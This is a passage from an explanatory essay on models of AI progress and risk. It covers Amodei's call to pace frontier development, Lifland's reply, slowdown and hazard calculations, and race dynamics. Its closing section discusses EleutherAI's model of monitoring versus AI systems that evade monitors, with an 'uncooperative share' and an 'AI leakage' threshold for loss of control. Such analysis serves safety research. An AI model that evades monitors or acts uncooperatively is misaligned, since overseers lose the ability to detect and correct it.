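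Some of the proposed policy options would also need more precise definitions to be enforceable. One is a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Limiting a capability measure A to one doubling a year allows A² to double twice a year. The regulator would have to choose a measure and explain why growth at that rate is dangerous.

### The value of an extra year

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers have to improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to the Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time to advance alignment.

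A growth model can estimate how much research must slow to gain that time. The table assumes that the critical level is a thousand times today's capability and uses the central estimates, with a blow-up date of 16.65 months. The last two columns give the fraction of full speed at which research could run.

| Capability when the slowdown starts | Time left at full speed | To gain one year | To gain two years |
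|---|---|---|---|
| today's level | 15.5 months | 56% | 39% |
| 10 times today's | 5.7 months | 32% | 19% |
| 100 times today's | 1.6 months | 12% | 6% |

Amodei expects progress to still seem fast under a slowdown. These equations are consistent with that if the slowdown starts immediately, since capability would rise a thousandfold in a little over two years even at 56 percent of full speed. A developer that waits until capability has risen a hundredfold would have to nearly stop.

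But the growth equation has no term for what people learn in the extra year. Hazard models have one, but the modeller has to assume a rate of learning. With the rate in Gan's model and a starting risk of 75 percent, one year of safety research before development resumes would lower the risk to 39 percent, and two years would lower it to 16 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take nearly five years. These figures exclude the danger from existing systems during the wait.

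The gap between two years and five helps explain a disagreement that followed Amodei's second essay. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. Amodei had earlier claimed that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Both claims can be true at the same rate of learning, because a large reduction from 75 percent can still leave a high risk. However, Gan's learning rate comes from an AI Futures Project example, so the calculation does not independently support Lifland.

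Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with help from AI systems. The growth equations can't settle that question. Better evidence would be how quickly researchers find and fix new kinds of misbehaviour, and whether the fixes still work on stronger systems.

A single growth equation also leaves out rivals. Suppose one developer delays its progress by two years, but a competitor eight months behind carries on at full speed. The world gains only eight months before somebody reaches the critical level. Amodei wants companies and then governments to coordinate, and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Lifland thinks the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown needed, so he wants an international agreement.

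Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the probability of an AI disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how people build and govern AI. The value of an extra year likewise depends on how people use it. Testing safeguards on current systems might prevent a disaster, while preparing larger training runs might achieve very little.

### Rough models and unstated ones

People who reject these models still make assumptions about the same quantities. Someone who expects safety to keep pace because the same AI systems will do both kinds of research is also using a model, though an unwritten one. In the race equations, that expectation holds only if λ_S − β_S is at least as large as λ − β, a condition that is easy to overlook in conversation.

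EleutherAI similarly defends its own attempt by arguing that capable AI will be better at both monitoring and evading monitors, and that verbal reasoning is a poor way to work out which effect is larger. It hopes such models could eventually give early warning of a loss of control, which would help people avoid restricting AI too little or too much. It calls its present model a proof of concept.

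Equations also make a recommendation easier to correct. A reader who considers 15 percent an acceptable uncooperative share can put that number into EleutherAI's model and find that monitoring needs to become 1.6 times as productive instead of about three times. The reader could not do this with a report that only called for "substantially more" monitoring.

People may repeat the number and forget the assumptions. Modellers can make this less likely by publishing the parameter value at which their advice would change. In EleutherAI's model, for example, present monitoring is enough to meet the 10 percent target if AI leakage is below about 0.03. Researchers can try to measure whether leakage is below that value, and policymakers can decide in advance what to do if it isn't.
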